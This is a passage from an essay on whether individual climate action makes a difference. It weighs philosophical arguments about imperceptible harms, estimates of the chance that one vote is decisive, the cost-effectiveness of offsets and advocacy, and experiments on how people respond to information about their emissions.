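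Some climate harm may be imperceptible, such as a rise in temperature too slight to feel. Parfit's torture case is the usual test. In Asker and Stefánsson's version, someone can receive up to a thousand electric shocks, each too weak to notice, but a thousand together are agony. If imperceptible harms don't count, one shock is not worse than none, two are not worse than one, and so on up to a thousand. It seems to follow that a thousand shocks are not worse than none, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that imperceptible harms must count.

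The chain holds only if "not worse than" is transitive, meaning that if A is not worse than B, and B is not worse than C, then A is not worse than C. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels deny that it is. Asker and Stefánsson show that transitivity can fail simply because some options are hard to compare. A career as a lawyer on $150,000 a year may be neither better nor worse than one as a banker on $200,000, because the two careers are so different. The banker's career may likewise be neither better nor worse than a lawyer's on $140,000. But the lawyer's career is plainly worse on $140,000 than on $150,000. In a chain of such comparisons, each option can be not worse than the one before it, even though the last is worse than the first.

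Vance instead denies that a single turn of the torturers' dial causes any harm, arguing that a pain nobody can feel makes no sense. On this view, there need not be an exact point at which the victim starts to feel worse, just as no single hair makes the difference between being bald and not. In *Emergence and Incremental Impact*, Chappell replies that this may be true of vague words such as "bald" but not of physical events, such as an engine failing for lack of oil, which either happen or don't.

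Length of life is like the engine in this respect. Any life is longer than, shorter than or as long as any other, and the comparison is transitive. If someone's life loses a microsecond a trillion times, it is more than 11 days shorter, so each of those losses must be real. On Broome's lower estimate, the next trillion tonnes of CO2, about 23 years of emissions at today's rate, will shorten lives by an average of about 20 days for each person now alive. On his higher estimate of 47 hours a tonne, the average would be nearly eight months. Asker and Stefánsson make the same argument about the amount of water in a region and about a person's risk of dying.

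This answers the claim that such small losses count for nothing. It doesn't prove that taking a microsecond from each of 8.2 billion people is as bad as taking more than two hours from one person, and Budolfson's torture dials give some reason to doubt it. If tiny losses together count for less than their sum, the woman should reduce the part of the $185 that comes from tiny losses, but not the part that comes from chances of real disasters.

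Nefsky doubts that even gradual processes help the case against driving. She says a single drive might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre, and that this need not change any of the harm the rising sea does. But a sea wall overflows at a definite height. If the next storm surge is equally likely to reach any height within a one-metre range around the top of a wall, an extra trillionth of a metre has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing an overflow. If an overflow would destroy $100 billion of property, the drive adds 10 cents of expected harm from one surge at one wall.

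Different kinds of harm can still be hard to compare. Asker and Stefánsson mention Hedden's example of a slight rise in temperature that makes life more comfortable for some people and riskier for others. Driving might then be neither better nor worse than staying at home, nor equally good. Decision theorists disagree about what to do in such cases, and some of their rules would let the woman drive. She can avoid the problem by counting only deaths, but she would then leave out much of the harm.

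### Breathing and offsetting

Bakshi objects that Broome's argument makes breathing and staying at home wrong, because it can be run again with "every nth breath" or "not driving" in place of the drive. The point about chaos still applies, since a breath disturbs the air too, but the average harm comes from the extra CO2 and not from the disturbance. Bakshi's examples of exercising and playing the clarinet fail for the same reason, though exercise can matter a little if it makes people eat more, since growing food causes emissions. If cycling makes the woman hungrier, she should subtract those emissions from her tonne.

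Bakshi also argues that Broome can't consistently recommend offsets. Once the woman has driven, the disturbance is spreading through the atmosphere, and planting trees won't undo it. The trees remove different molecules from the ones she emitted and cause disturbances of their own. This is true, and it matters to someone who objects to changing who lives and who dies. But the woman wants less harm overall, so it doesn't matter to her which molecules of CO2 are removed. If a project really removes a tonne one year after she emits one, the air holds the extra tonne for a year. That is a third of 1% of the 300 years that Asker and Stefánsson take as a minimum, so if the $185 of harm were spread evenly over those years, the delay would cause about 60 cents of harm.

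## Whether influencing others, voting or giving does more than cutting

A driver can do something about the climate without giving up the car, by buying offsets or, as Sinnott-Armstrong recommends, by working to change the law. Broome thinks the woman's money would do more good in a malaria charity than in any offset. But voting, marching and giving are also small acts by one person, so the doubts about whether cycling makes a difference apply to them too.

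### One vote among millions

Nefsky points out that the same difficulty arises for one signature on a petition or one more person at a protest as for one drive. Many signatures might sway a government, but it is hard to believe that its decision depends on any single one. Freiman, who thinks one vote is usually as futile as one bike ride, accuses Sinnott-Armstrong and Budolfson of inconsistency for excusing people from cutting emissions but not from supporting climate policy.

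Budolfson answers that voting, unlike cutting emissions, requires almost no sacrifice. Freiman replies that only an informed vote does any good, and that becoming informed takes work because a voter has to find out what the candidates propose, whether it would work, and how much her own loyalties distort her judgement. In a 2009 poll that Freiman cites, only 24% of Americans knew what cap-and-trade was.

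His accusation works against anyone who treats a tiny chance as no chance. Wagner and Weitzman, in *The planet won't notice you recycle, and your vote doesn't count*, treat the chance that one vote matters this way, though they still want people to vote. Yet Weitzman's own dismal theorem lets tiny probabilities of catastrophe dominate a calculation. Multiplying the chance by the stake, instead of treating the chance as zero, can give a very different answer.

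*Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* sets out the calculation. Let B be the benefit to everyone of electing the better candidate, and d the chance that one vote makes or breaks a tie. If a coin toss settles ties, such a vote raises the better candidate's chance of winning by only a half, so the expected benefit of voting is

½ × B × d

Suppose the election affects N citizens, who gain b each on average, so that B is b × N. If d is at least 1/N, the vote is worth at least ½b to the public, so it is worth casting whenever b is more than twice what voting costs the voter. In the paper's example, the US government raises about $10,000 a year in tax per citizen. If one candidate would spend it 5% more efficiently, the average citizen gains $500 and a vote is worth $250 to the public.

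The hard number to estimate is d. The philosopher Jason Brennan imagines a candidate whose victory is worth $33 billion, and 122 million voters who each have a 50.5% chance of supporting her. One vote for her then has an expected value of 4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰ dollars. This is so small because the example treats the 50.5% as certain. Her expected lead is then about 1.2 million votes, and luck could change that by only a few tens of thousands. If each voter's chance of supporting her were exactly 50%, the same method would put the chance of a tie at about one in 14,000.

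Nobody knows the share that precisely before an election. If it is equally likely to be anything from 47.5% to 53.5%, there are about 7.3 million possible totals, and a vote for Brennan's candidate is worth about $2,200. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord argues more generally that unless the result is a foregone conclusion, the chance that one vote decides it can't be much lower than one in the number of voters. He assumes only that the probabilities of the different vote shares rise to a single peak and then fall.

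### What a vote is worth in tonnes

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 American presidential election. Using polls from the week before, they multiplied the chance that a state would be necessary for victory by the chance of a tie there. By their estimate, the average voter had a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding the election, and voters in the closest states had about a 1-in-10-million chance. Neyman (2024), in *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, estimated a 1-in-3-million chance for a voter in Pennsylvania.

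Carbon Brief's *Trump election win could add 4bn tonnes to US emissions by 2030* (2024) compared emissions under President Biden's climate policies with emissions if Donald Trump reversed them. The table shows how many tonnes a voter could have expected to prevent by opposing Trump if the same 4 billion tonnes had been at stake in each election.

| Voter | Chance of deciding the result | Expected tonnes prevented |
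|---|---|---|
| Average American, 2008 | 1 in 60 million | 33 |
| Voter in one of the closest states, 2008 | 1 in 10 million | 200 |
| Pennsylvania, 2024 (Neyman) | 1 in 3 million | 1,300 |
| Pennsylvania, 2024 (a reader of Neyman's post) | 1 in 874,000 | 4,600 |

The first two rows include the halving for ties. The other two estimates already give the rise in a candidate's chance of winning.

Even the lowest figure equals 33 years of the woman's cycling, but all the inputs are uncertain. The chance of one vote deciding the result can change a lot as an election approaches. The reader made the higher estimate for Pennsylvania in the last week. When Neyman repeated the calculation that week, the chance had risen to about 1 in 1 million because the race had stayed close. Trump won the state by more than 100,000 votes, so no single vote there changed the result. In a state that always votes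 for one party, the chance is practically zero.

The 4 billion tonnes come from six models that differ in their assumptions about growth, fuel costs and technology. Carbon Brief warns that Biden's policies might have proved hard to undo, which would make the figure too high. The figure also leaves out Trump's plans to expand drilling, which would make it too low. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020) argues that people who call voting an effective way to do good often make up the value of electing their candidate. Still, if the true figure were a tenth of Carbon Brief's estimate, the average American's vote would be worth about 3.3 tonnes, more than three years of cycling would save.

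The voter could also be wrong about which candidate is better for the climate. If she is right with probability r, the expected benefit is multiplied by 2r − 1, because a mistaken vote does as much harm as a correct one does good. For a voter who is right 60% of the time, the expected benefit falls from 33 tonnes to about 6.7, while for one who is right 95% of the time it is 30. At $185 a tonne the difference is worth over $4,000, so Freiman's point about what it takes to become informed is a good reason to read up before an election rather than stay at home.

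Some published figures for the climate value of a vote are much less useful to her. *Want to make an impact on climate change?* (2021), by Wynes and colleagues, studies Canada's 2019 election, in which the main parties disagreed sharply about climate policy. It estimates how much the winners' policies would cut emissions and divides the total among voters, as a carbon calculator divides a plane's emissions among its passengers. The result is 6.7 tonnes per voter, or 34.2 counting only people who voted for a winning candidate, according to Bloomberg's *Australia Voted for Climate Action. Here's How Elections Impact Carbon Cuts* (2022). Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada's *Cool the Planet with Your Vote* (2026) divides 771 million tonnes among the 5.7 million people who voted for a winning candidate in the 2025 election and gets 135 tonnes each over ten years.

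These figures measure contribution, so they credit a person whose candidate won by 10,000 votes even though she would have had the same government if she had stayed at home. Dividing the total among all the voters gives a better estimate of a vote's expected effect, because the chance of deciding an open race is roughly one in the number of voters. Leaving out the losing side's votes inflates the estimate, because nobody knows before the count which votes those are. Very close results do happen. In 2025 a candidate won the Quebec district of Terrebonne by one vote, and the Supreme Court of Canada later overturned the result.

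None of this is a reason to keep the car. Voting takes a few hours every few years and doesn't use up the time or comfort she would give up by cycling. Political work competes with cycling if it takes up her evenings, but then she needs an estimate of what that work achieves, and a march has no official count to base one on.

### The same money spent elsewhere

Broome compares two uses of $10. Spent on a reliable offset, it prevents a tonne of emissions and saves about 4 hours of life. Malaria charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for $5,000 or less, so if each person saved lives another 30 years, $10 saves more than 500 hours of life.

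Broome recommends a different balance for governments. As a government spends more on malaria, the cheapest ways of saving lives run out and each further dollar saves fewer lives. Broome thinks a few hundred billion dollars would eradicate the disease, whereas climate change needs tens of trillions. One person's gift is too small to use up the cheapest ways of saving lives.

Founders Pledge recommends a third option, charities that campaign for climate policy. It estimates that the two it favoured, the Clean Air Task Force and the Coalition for Rainforest Nations, had averted emissions at an expected cost of less than $10 a tonne. Such estimates multiply the tonnes a policy saves by the chance that the charity made the difference, then divide the charity's spending by the result. Founders Pledge later calculated a cost of about 11 cents a tonne for the Clean Air Task Force's work on a 2018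 US tax credit for carbon capture, assuming a 5% chance that the group was essential in bringing the policy forward by two years and a 50% chance that the policy achieves nothing.

| Use of $100 | Tonnes prevented | Hours of life at 4 hours a tonne | Hours of life at 47 hours a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling for a year, with no displacement | 1 | 4 | 47 |
| Average offsets, 16% of them real | 1.6 | 6 | 75 |
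| Climate advocacy at $10 a tonne | 10 | 40 | 470 |
| Climate advocacy at 11 cents a tonne | 909 | 3,600 | 43,000 |
| Malaria charity | none | 5,300 | 5,300 |

These hours don't include the other harms of warming. Deaths make up about half of the $185 estimate, so counting every harm might double the climate figures. Cycling and offsets would still be far behind the malaria charity. Advocacy could rank above or below it, depending on which estimate is right.

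The evidence is much stronger for some rows than for others. Researchers have given mosquito nets to randomly chosen villages and compared deaths there with deaths in other villages, which shows roughly what would have happened without the nets. Nobody can run such a trial on a tax credit, so the 5% is a judgement, made by people who work for an organisation that recommends the charity to donors. If the true chance were 0.5%, a tonne would cost $1.10. Advocacy would be as expensive as cycling if the chance were about 1 in 18,000.

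Giving Green, which also advises donors, modelled climate activism in 2021. Its inputs were the emissions that two bills before Congress would cut by 2030, how much activism raised each bill's chance of passing, how often such bills come up, and what the activism cost. It used the revenue of the Sunrise Movement, a youth campaign, as a stand-in for the cost, and called its results rough. The result depends mostly on how much activism raises the chance of passing. If a $50 million campaign makes a law that would save 5 billion tonnes one percentage point more likely to pass, each tonne saved costs $1. At a tenth of a point, a tonne costs $10, and at a hundredth of a point it costs $100, which is no better than cycling. Nobody can distinguish these cases using opinion polls or vote counts.

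Laws can also be repealed. Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, a large package of climate subsidies, in 2022. In July 2025 it removed nearly all of the act's tax credits for renewable energy, electric vehicles and clean manufacturing, according to Carbon Brief's *Trump's big beautiful bill blows US emissions goal by 7bn tonnes* (2025). An estimate that credited campaigners with all the emissions cuts expected from the act up to 2030 would now be too high.

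Gifts to election campaigns have similar problems. Wynes and colleagues calculated that donations to a 2018 campaign for a carbon fee in Washington State could have cut emissions for about $7 a tonne, but the fee's supporters lost. The early count was 56% to 44% against (Common Dreams, 2018), so a donor whose gift won a few hundred more votes would not have changed the result. Wynes advises donors to look for close, little-noticed races in which the candidates differ widely on climate, but many donors don't do this. Amy McGrath, for example, raised over $80 million for a US Senate race that she had a 4% chance of winning.

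If the woman gives $100 instead of cycling, she has to take the money from something else, because driving saves her $100 worth of time and comfort, not cash. If she never gives it, the comparison with malaria nets doesn't justify driving. If she does, she is no worse off than if she had cycled, and on every row of the table except the first she has probably done more good. She could also do both, and pay for part of the gift with the money she saves on diesel.

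Giving to a malaria charity doesn't serve her stated aim of reducing climate harm. But if she has that aim because climate change would kill people, many of them in poor countries, the charity protects similar people. If she feels responsible for her own emissions, saving someone from malaria doesn't remove those emissions.

### People who copy her

Broome allows that an individual's cuts may be politically useful, because they show that she cares and may help to influence her government. Cullity calls it "fanciful" to think that simply using less energy sends an effective political signal, though he accepts that joining a campaign can. Nefsky thinks a friend who sees eco-friendly products in someone's house might switch to them, but that many people have only a tiny chance of influencing others enough to affect climate harm.

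The woman doesn't need that much influence. In the formula (1 − d + m) × h, m is the tonnes other people cut because of her example. If others undo half of her cut and a tonne does $185 of harm, cycling is worth $100 once m reaches 0.04, or 40 kilograms a year. One colleague could cut that much by following her example and skipping two 50-mile drives a year, which would be enough if the colleague doesn't lose much by it. Under a watertight emissions cap, she would need about half a tonne from people whose emissions the cap doesn't cover.

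Solar panels provide the best measurements of copying, because every installation has a date and an address. Marcello Graziano and Kenneth Gillingham (2015) studied Connecticut and found that one more installation within half a mile in the previous year led to about 0.44 more installations in a neighbourhood. Neighbours are often alike, so they might buy panels at about the same time without copying one another. Bryan Bollinger and Gillingham (2012) dealt with this in California by using the delay between ordering panels and installing them, because neighbours respond when the panels appear on the roof, not when the owner decides to buy them.

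If each installation leads to 0.44 more, m is nearly half of what the first household saves. But solar panels can save a household money, and some of the neighbours might have bought them a few years later anyway. Cuts that are more of a sacrifice, such as cycling in the rain, are less attractive to copy, and the evidence that they influence others is weaker. Steve Westlake surveyed people who knew someone who had given up flying because of climate change, and about half said they flew less as a result. The answers were self-reported and the sample was not random, so the true share is probably lower. Scholars Strategy Network's *Debunking the "I Can't Make Any Difference" Rationale for Inaction* argues that nobody can tell whose example will prompt others to act, but it offers no data.

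### Advocates who do what they recommend

Setting an example may have more effect when combined with persuasion. Gordon Kraft-Todd, Bollinger, Gillingham and colleagues (2018) studied a programme that recruited volunteers to promote solar panels in 58 Connecticut towns. Volunteers who had installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8% more households than those who hadn't. The volunteers weren't randomly assigned, so keener volunteers or sunnier towns could explain some of the gap. But the researchers also ran survey experiments, in which people were more willing to install panels if the advocate had done so, because they inferred that the advocate believed in the panels.

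Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber asked Americans to judge climate researchers whose own energy use varied. Researchers with large footprints seemed less credible, and their audiences were less willing to save energy. In a 2019 study they found that an advocate's large footprint also lowered support for the policies she recommended. The effect was much smaller if she had since cut her emissions.

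If the woman never talks to anyone about the climate, she has no credibility to protect. But if she runs a campaign that leads people to cut ten tonnes a year, and cycling makes her even 5% more persuasive, m is half a tonne. With half of her own cut displaced, she then prevents $185 of harm, well above the $100 that cycling costs. So people who campaign to change the law, as Sinnott-Armstrong recommends, have a better reason than most to leave the SUV at home.

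### Footprints and blame

In the mid-2000s the oil company BP advertised an online calculator that let people work out their carbon footprints. Critics say that BP and others promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint to shift blame from oil companies to their customers. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes (2021) analysed 180 of ExxonMobil's climate documents and found that its public advertising presented climate change as a matter of consumer demand. BP's American arm gave $13 million to the campaign against Washington State's proposed carbon fee, according to Audubon. Opponents of the fee raised $31.3 million in all, and supporters raised $15.3 million.

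In *The false dichotomy of systemic and individual behaviour change*, on Sustainability by Numbers, the data researcher Hannah Ritchie finds it believable that BP was happy to put the responsibility on individuals. But Ritchie thinks footprints are still useful, because they show people which of their habits matter. The concept is also older than BP's campaign, since the ecologists William Rees and Mathis Wackernagel developed the "ecological footprint" in the 1990s.

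Ritchie also criticises the popular claim that 100 companies are responsible for 71% of emissions, because it counts state-owned producers as companies and assigns the 100 companies all the emissions from their fuel, whoever burns it. According to *Climate Politics between Conflict and Complexity*, naming an enemy has helped activists, but the story of the 100 companies leaves out something important.

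The 71% figure and the personal footprint both measure contribution. The same litre of diesel counts in both BP's total and the driver's, and neither total shows what would happen if BP or the driver stopped. BP's motives therefore don't affect how much a cut achieves. They would matter if its advertising made people who attended to their own footprints lose interest in climate laws.

### Whether cutting replaces politics

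Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries and found that those more willing to change their own behaviour also tended to support climate policies, with a correlation of 0.6. A researcher commenting on Ritchie's article objects that such correlations don't show what would happen if people were persuaded to cut their emissions. Attention is limited, and a person who has done something easy may feel that it is enough.

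Several experiments support the objection. Seth Werfel (2017) surveyed more than 14,000 people in Japan and asked a randomly chosen group to report how they had saved energy after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. This group was less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among people who had done more. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) found in six experiments that offering people a policy that enrolled households in green electricity by default reduced their support for a carbon tax. The effect disappeared when the researchers told them how little the policy would achieve.

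In a 2025 experiment with 3,895 Americans, Danielle Goldwert and colleagues taught people which lifestyle changes save the most carbon. They became more committed to those changes but less committed to collective action such as voting and marching. By contrast, Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) concluded that a focus on personal behaviour "rarely hinders and can boost" support for climate policy.

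These studies mostly measure what people say right after reading a text or answering questions, and those responses may not last until an election. They also test messages aimed at the public, so their findings are mainly useful to campaigners. The woman may not react like the average participant, and she can both cycle and vote.

She does have to watch for it, because her vote could save far more than her cycling. Four years of cycling saves four tonnes, or two if other people undo half. If her vote is worth 33 tonnes, as for the average American in the table, and cycling makes her about six percentage points less likely to vote in a presidential election, that would cancel the two-tonne saving.

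## What people believe about their own effect, and what they do when told

The woman with the car can look up estimates of what a tonne of CO2 does, though they disagree. Most people deciding whether to drive have never seen one. If they badly underestimate their effect, some may be keeping their cars because they wrongly think giving them up would make little difference. Economists and psychologists have measured how wrong people are and tested whether correcting them changes their choices.

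### Ice, hours and square metres

Semken thinks the available statistics don't help anyone judge whether one person can have a tangible effect, so set out to express the marginal impact of a tonne of emissions in physical terms. Researchers fit a simplified curve, called an emulator, to climate models' projections of an outcome such as glacier melt. The curve's slope at the expected level of global emissions gives the effect of one tonne more or less. If the curve showed that emitting 10 billion fewer tonnes would save 40 cubic kilometres of ice by 2100, each tonne avoided would save 4,000 litres.

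Semken gave that figure for ice in 2023 and 2024, and also estimated that avoiding a tonne adds 6 hours to people's lives in total and keeps 5 square metres of vegetation from turning into a different ecosystem. The October 2025 version gives less precise figures of thousands of litres, several hours and multiple square metres. A companion project with climate scientists covers 19 outcomes, from crop failure to wildfires. It tracks six sources of uncertainty, including the choice of climate model, the shape of the fitted curve and the world's future emissions.

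The figures look about right. Six hours is close to Broome's lower estimate of 4. For glaciers, Carbon Brief reported a separate finding that each tonne of CO2 eventually melts about 16 tonnes of ice. Semken's 4,000 litres weigh under 4 tonnes, but glaciers take centuries to adjust and Semken stops counting in 2100.

People's guesses are far lower. In 2024 Semken put the average underestimate at a factor of 100. Semken's November 2023 abstract gave a factor of 100,000, and the 2025 version gives only "orders of magnitude". The table shows what each factor would mean for a single tonne.

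| Effect of one tonne by 2100 | Climate models | Guess 100 times too low | Guess 100,000 times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glacier ice melted | 4,000 litres | 40 litres | 40 millilitres |
| Life lost, all people together | 6 hours | 3.6 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| Vegetation changing ecosystem | 5 square metres | 500 square centimetres | Half a square centimetre |

An average like this depends heavily on the smallest answers, and someone who answers zero is wrong by infinitely many orders of magnitude, so the researcher has to decide how to count that answer. But even the smaller error could reverse the woman's decision. If a tonne takes 6 hours of life, cycling is worth $100 to her once she values an hour of a stranger's life at about $17. If she thinks it takes 3.6 minutes, she would need to value that hour at nearly $1,700.

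It's less clear that people use these guesses when they decide. Hardly anyone has thought about how many litres of ice a tonne of CO2 melts, so a respondent may have made up a wild answer on the spot. A survey showing that people don't know their effect doesn't show that they would have cycled if they had known.

### Two mistakes about how the climate works

Semken found that people also mistake climate change for a threshold game, in which a group must reach a known target and any effort that falls short of it is wasted. On that view, a cut in emissions is pointless once the world has missed the target. In the climate models, a tonne emitted after that still does harm, and nobody knows where the thresholds are.

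People also think that their own cut achieves more if others cut too, which economists call strategic complementarity. In the models, a tonne does the same harm or less when everyone else is cutting. Broome's two estimates of life lost, 4 and 47 hours a tonne, show how large the difference could be. According to the models, a driver who says that her cuts will count only when China cuts its emissions is wrong, because they prevent at least as much harm when China doesn't.

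But she may think it unfair to cut her emissions while others don't, or expect that one country's cuts alone will never lead to a treaty. Neither view requires a mistake about the climate. Asking her how much ice one tonne melts with and without other people's cuts, rather than whether her cut is "worth it", can separate the physical error from the complaint about fairness.

### What happened when people learned the figures

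In a randomised trial, Semken showed the climate scientists' findings to some subjects but not others. Three days later, the informed group's belief that they could make a difference was 0.29 standard deviations stronger than the other group's, and their intentions to cut emissions were 0.11 standard deviations stronger. If intentions are normally distributed, a randomly chosen informed person would have a stronger intention than a randomly chosen uninformed person about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the information had no effect.

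Subjects also gave real money to reduce emissions. Those given the information gave £14 (18%) more, which implies about £92 rather than £78. Semken considers providing the information a cost-effective way to cut emissions. People who learn that others are cutting emissions might make less effort themselves, because a tonne then does no more harm than before and perhaps less. But Semken's model of "threshold thinking" predicts that total emissions still fall after people respond to one another.

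Semken's subjects learned that a tonne does perhaps a hundred times as much harm as they had thought, yet they gave only £14, or 18%, more. Some may not have believed the figures, and some may already have been giving all they could spare. But if most of the £78 had been based on a calculation of harm prevented, such a large correction should have raised it much more. People seem to have given it largely for other reasons.

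Semken registered a trial in February 2026, with 600 participants in two equal groups. Everyone learns what a tonne means in miles of driving, and one group also sees the marginal impact figures, an account of the two mistakes and a video. Each person then decides how much of £200 to give to atmosfair, an offset provider that charges about £20 a tonne. Semken carries out the decisions of only two participants, drawn at random. The pilot found an effect of 0.23 standard deviations, and the planned sample would detect an effect that size about nine times in ten. The registry entry, last updated in March 2026, contains no results.

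Because one group receives all the information together, the trial cannot separate the effect of the litres of ice from that of the correction about thresholds. It also measures gifts to an offset provider, which cost money but involve no discomfort. The marginal impact leaves out displacement. If others undo 40% of the woman's tonne, the 6 hours become 3.6, which is still 60 times the estimate of someone who understates the original 6 hours by a factor of 100.

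Other experiments cast doubt on whether information leads to costly action. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested several short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The best of them strengthened climate beliefs by 2.3% and support for policy by 2.6%, but none got people to do more of a more effortful task that led to trees being planted, and several got them to do less. In *The Cost of Climate Action* (2024), people who received climate information gave an average of $13.38 to climate activism, compared with $15.17 among people who didn't. That information differed from Semken's, which was about what a tonne achieves. News about the size of the problem may make a gift look smaller.

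The source of the information may also matter. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) compared a chatbot that tailored its climate advice to the user with a web search, an ordinary chatbot and no help at all. Only the tailored chatbot raised both people's knowledge of what different actions achieve and their intentions to take the effective ones. But it did not improve knowledge more than the web search did, so any advantage it has is in motivating people. The experiment measured intentions, which people may not act on.

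### Paying without asking what it buys

Kurtis, Ockenfels and Rehák (2025), in *Willing to Act, Failing to Impact*, measured how much people give separately from how well they use it. In two online experiments, 1,500 Americans calculated their carbon footprints, then each received $50 and decided how much to spend on deleting EU emission allowances. They then divided that amount between their own footprint and a stranger's. Each dollar removed 2% of the monthly footprint it was spent on, so money spent on the larger footprint always removed more CO2.

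Suppose she emits one tonne a month, the stranger emits two, and she spends $24. The money removes 0.48 tonnes if she puts it towards her own footprint and 0.96 tonnes if she puts it towards the stranger's. Someone who cares only about the climate should therefore spend all of it on the stranger's footprint.

About 75% of the subjects gave something, and the average contribution was $24. But on average only 67% of the money in one experiment and 60% in the other went towards the larger footprint, compared with the 50% expected if people had ignored which footprint was larger. In the control group of the second experiment, people put 47% of their money towards their own footprint when the stranger's was larger and 68% when it was smaller. If they had considered only impact, they would have put in 0% and 100%.

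The theory also has trouble explaining why so many people gave about half of the $50. The $24 removed about 0.6 tonnes, at roughly $40 a tonne. An impartial person who accepts a harm of $185 a tonne should spend all $50. Someone who gives strangers' losses a tenth of the weight of her own values the same tonne at $18.50, so she should spend nothing. A person unsure of the harm would use the expected figure, so she should also spend all or nothing. Most people wouldn't become noticeably poorer as they spent the $50, so that doesn't explain stopping partway either.

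A sharing rule explains it better, and a quarter of the subjects mentioned something like a "fair ratio". When Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2022), in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, let Americans divide $450 between themselves and the climate, the average gift was again half, $225. That was enough to avoid about 8 tonnes, more than ten times as much as in the experiments by Kurtis and colleagues.

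Many people also passed up free information. In one group the researchers hid the stranger's footprint behind a link, and people clicked on it only 60% of the time. Someone who is sure that hers is the largest footprint in the study learns nothing useful from the link, but this doesn't explain the pattern, because the people with most to learn were no more likely to click. The data also didn't support the researchers' expectation that people would avoid the figure as an excuse for favouring their own footprint.

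Subjects who learned that outsiders would see their remaining footprint and rate how much they disapproved of it spent more on allowances but used the money less effectively. This is understandable, since the raters saw only the subject's own footprint. A United Nations video about personal responsibility increased both the amount spent and the share that went to the larger footprint.

Many people in the experiment removed less CO2 than their money could have removed, but this doesn't show that they chose irrationally. Asked to explain their choices, 47% gave reasons that fit a concern for total impact, 14% mentioned fairness and 11% said they were focusing on their own footprint. Someone who wants to clean up after herself is right to spend on her own footprint, and she doesn't need the hidden link. The clearest case of irrationality would be a subject who says she wants the greatest reduction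 and then funds the smaller footprint. The woman with the car would be in the same position if she gave up $100 worth of comfort to cycle but refused to look at the price of an offset.

### The carbon in the shopping basket

Economists who questioned 1,022 American consumers found that people generally underestimate the carbon emissions from the food they buy, most of all from beef and coffee. The consumers were also willing to pay a fair amount to avoid emissions. Correcting their beliefs produced no detectable change in what they bought, even though a carbon label ought to work under these two conditions.

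This is partly because people were willing to pay quite a lot to avoid a small amount of CO2 but not much more to avoid a large one. Suppose a shopper would pay 50 cents to avoid one kilogram and 70 cents to avoid ten. If she learns that a steak emits ten kilograms rather than five, she would pay only a few cents more to avoid those emissions, which is too little to change what she buys. Kurtis and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people were as willing to buy an offset that covered little CO2 as one at the same price that covered more. Only people who saw different amounts side by side responded to the difference, and then only in part.

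People are also unsure of their guesses. When another survey asked Americans for the full range of emissions they thought possible for each product, only 6% were highly confident. This uncertainty can make a shopper less willing to act. If avoiding the tenth kilogram of emissions matters much less to her than avoiding the first, the chance that a product is very polluting adds little to her reason to avoid it.

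A null result here counts against the idea that people fail to cut their emissions mainly because they don't know the numbers. It can't settle whether shoppers are rational, because someone who likes steak much more than chicken may know its footprint exactly and still buy it. The experiment by Danielle Goldwert and colleagues had more hopeful results. According to Stanford's *Why common climate messaging often backfires*, its participants overrated familiar habits such as recycling but readily committed to more effective ones once they knew the difference. However, these were only commitments, and people can commit to eating less beef without giving anything up that day.

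### When the better choice is free

Information worked much better in the German experiment by Flörchinger and colleagues, where the choices cost respondents nothing. Respondents chose between cancelling ten EU allowances, cutting ten tonnes at a coal plant, and doing half of each. Only 11% to 16% of them, depending on the group, ranked the options correctly by their effect on total emissions. They then read an expert's estimate of how much each option would reduce total emissions, and chose again. The researchers carried out one in sixty of the choices with public money.

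| Option | Tonnes really saved | First choice | After the expert's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel ten allowances | 10 | 21% | 40% |
| Half of each | 7.1 | 46% | 34% |
| Cut ten tonnes at the coal plant | 4.2 | 18% | 9% |
| No climate action | 0 | 8% | 6% |
| Don't know or no answer | | 7% | 10% |

The table covers everyone who finished the survey, but the main analysis keeps only the 1,161 people who chose one of the three climate options both times. In its baseline group, the share choosing the allowances rose by 21.7 percentage points and the share choosing the coal plant fell by 10.3 points. Before they had any information, people were 36 to 52 points more likely to choose an option if they believed it was the single most effective.

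So these people were trying to do the most good and had the facts wrong. The researchers looked for motivated reasoning, in which people resist facts that don't suit them, and found none. People who had protested against coal shifted away from the coal plant by 35.6 points, compared with 9.1 points for the others, though there were only 24 protesters.

The average saving per respondent rose only from about 6.1 tonnes to 6.8 after people read the expert's estimate, because a third still chose the mixture. Every group read the estimate, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers compared each person's second choice with their first. Some respondents may have switched because they took being asked the same question again after seeing an expert's ranking as a hint. The bigger limitation is that nobody had to give anything up. The experiment shows that people can use information to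 choose between means to an end, but not how much comfort they would give up for that end.

### What people think others are doing

People may also hold back because they think few others care. Andre and colleagues found that Americans vastly underestimate how many of their fellow citizens try to fight global warming and how many think others should. Correcting these estimates raised donations, most of all among people who doubted that climate change was real or dangerous.

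This result is hard to explain by a simple calculation of harm. Given the climate models, someone who learns that more people are cutting emissions than she thought has no reason to cut more herself, and perhaps a reason to cut slightly less. The result makes more sense if people reason as members of a team and need to trust that the others will do their part. A sceptic may also take the number of people who act as evidence that the problem is real. The experiment measures the change in donations, so it cannot distinguish these reasons.

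Later studies are less encouraging. University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little* describes research led by Matthew Barnfield in which learning how much support climate policies have made people slightly more likely to think the policies could happen, but the effect had faded by the follow-up survey. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* covers a set of surveys that compared people's guesses with what others did. In one, participants raised money for WWF by completing pages of a task and then guessed how many pages their peers had completed. The overall finding was that correcting such guesses may not make people do more.

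### Games with a hidden cliff

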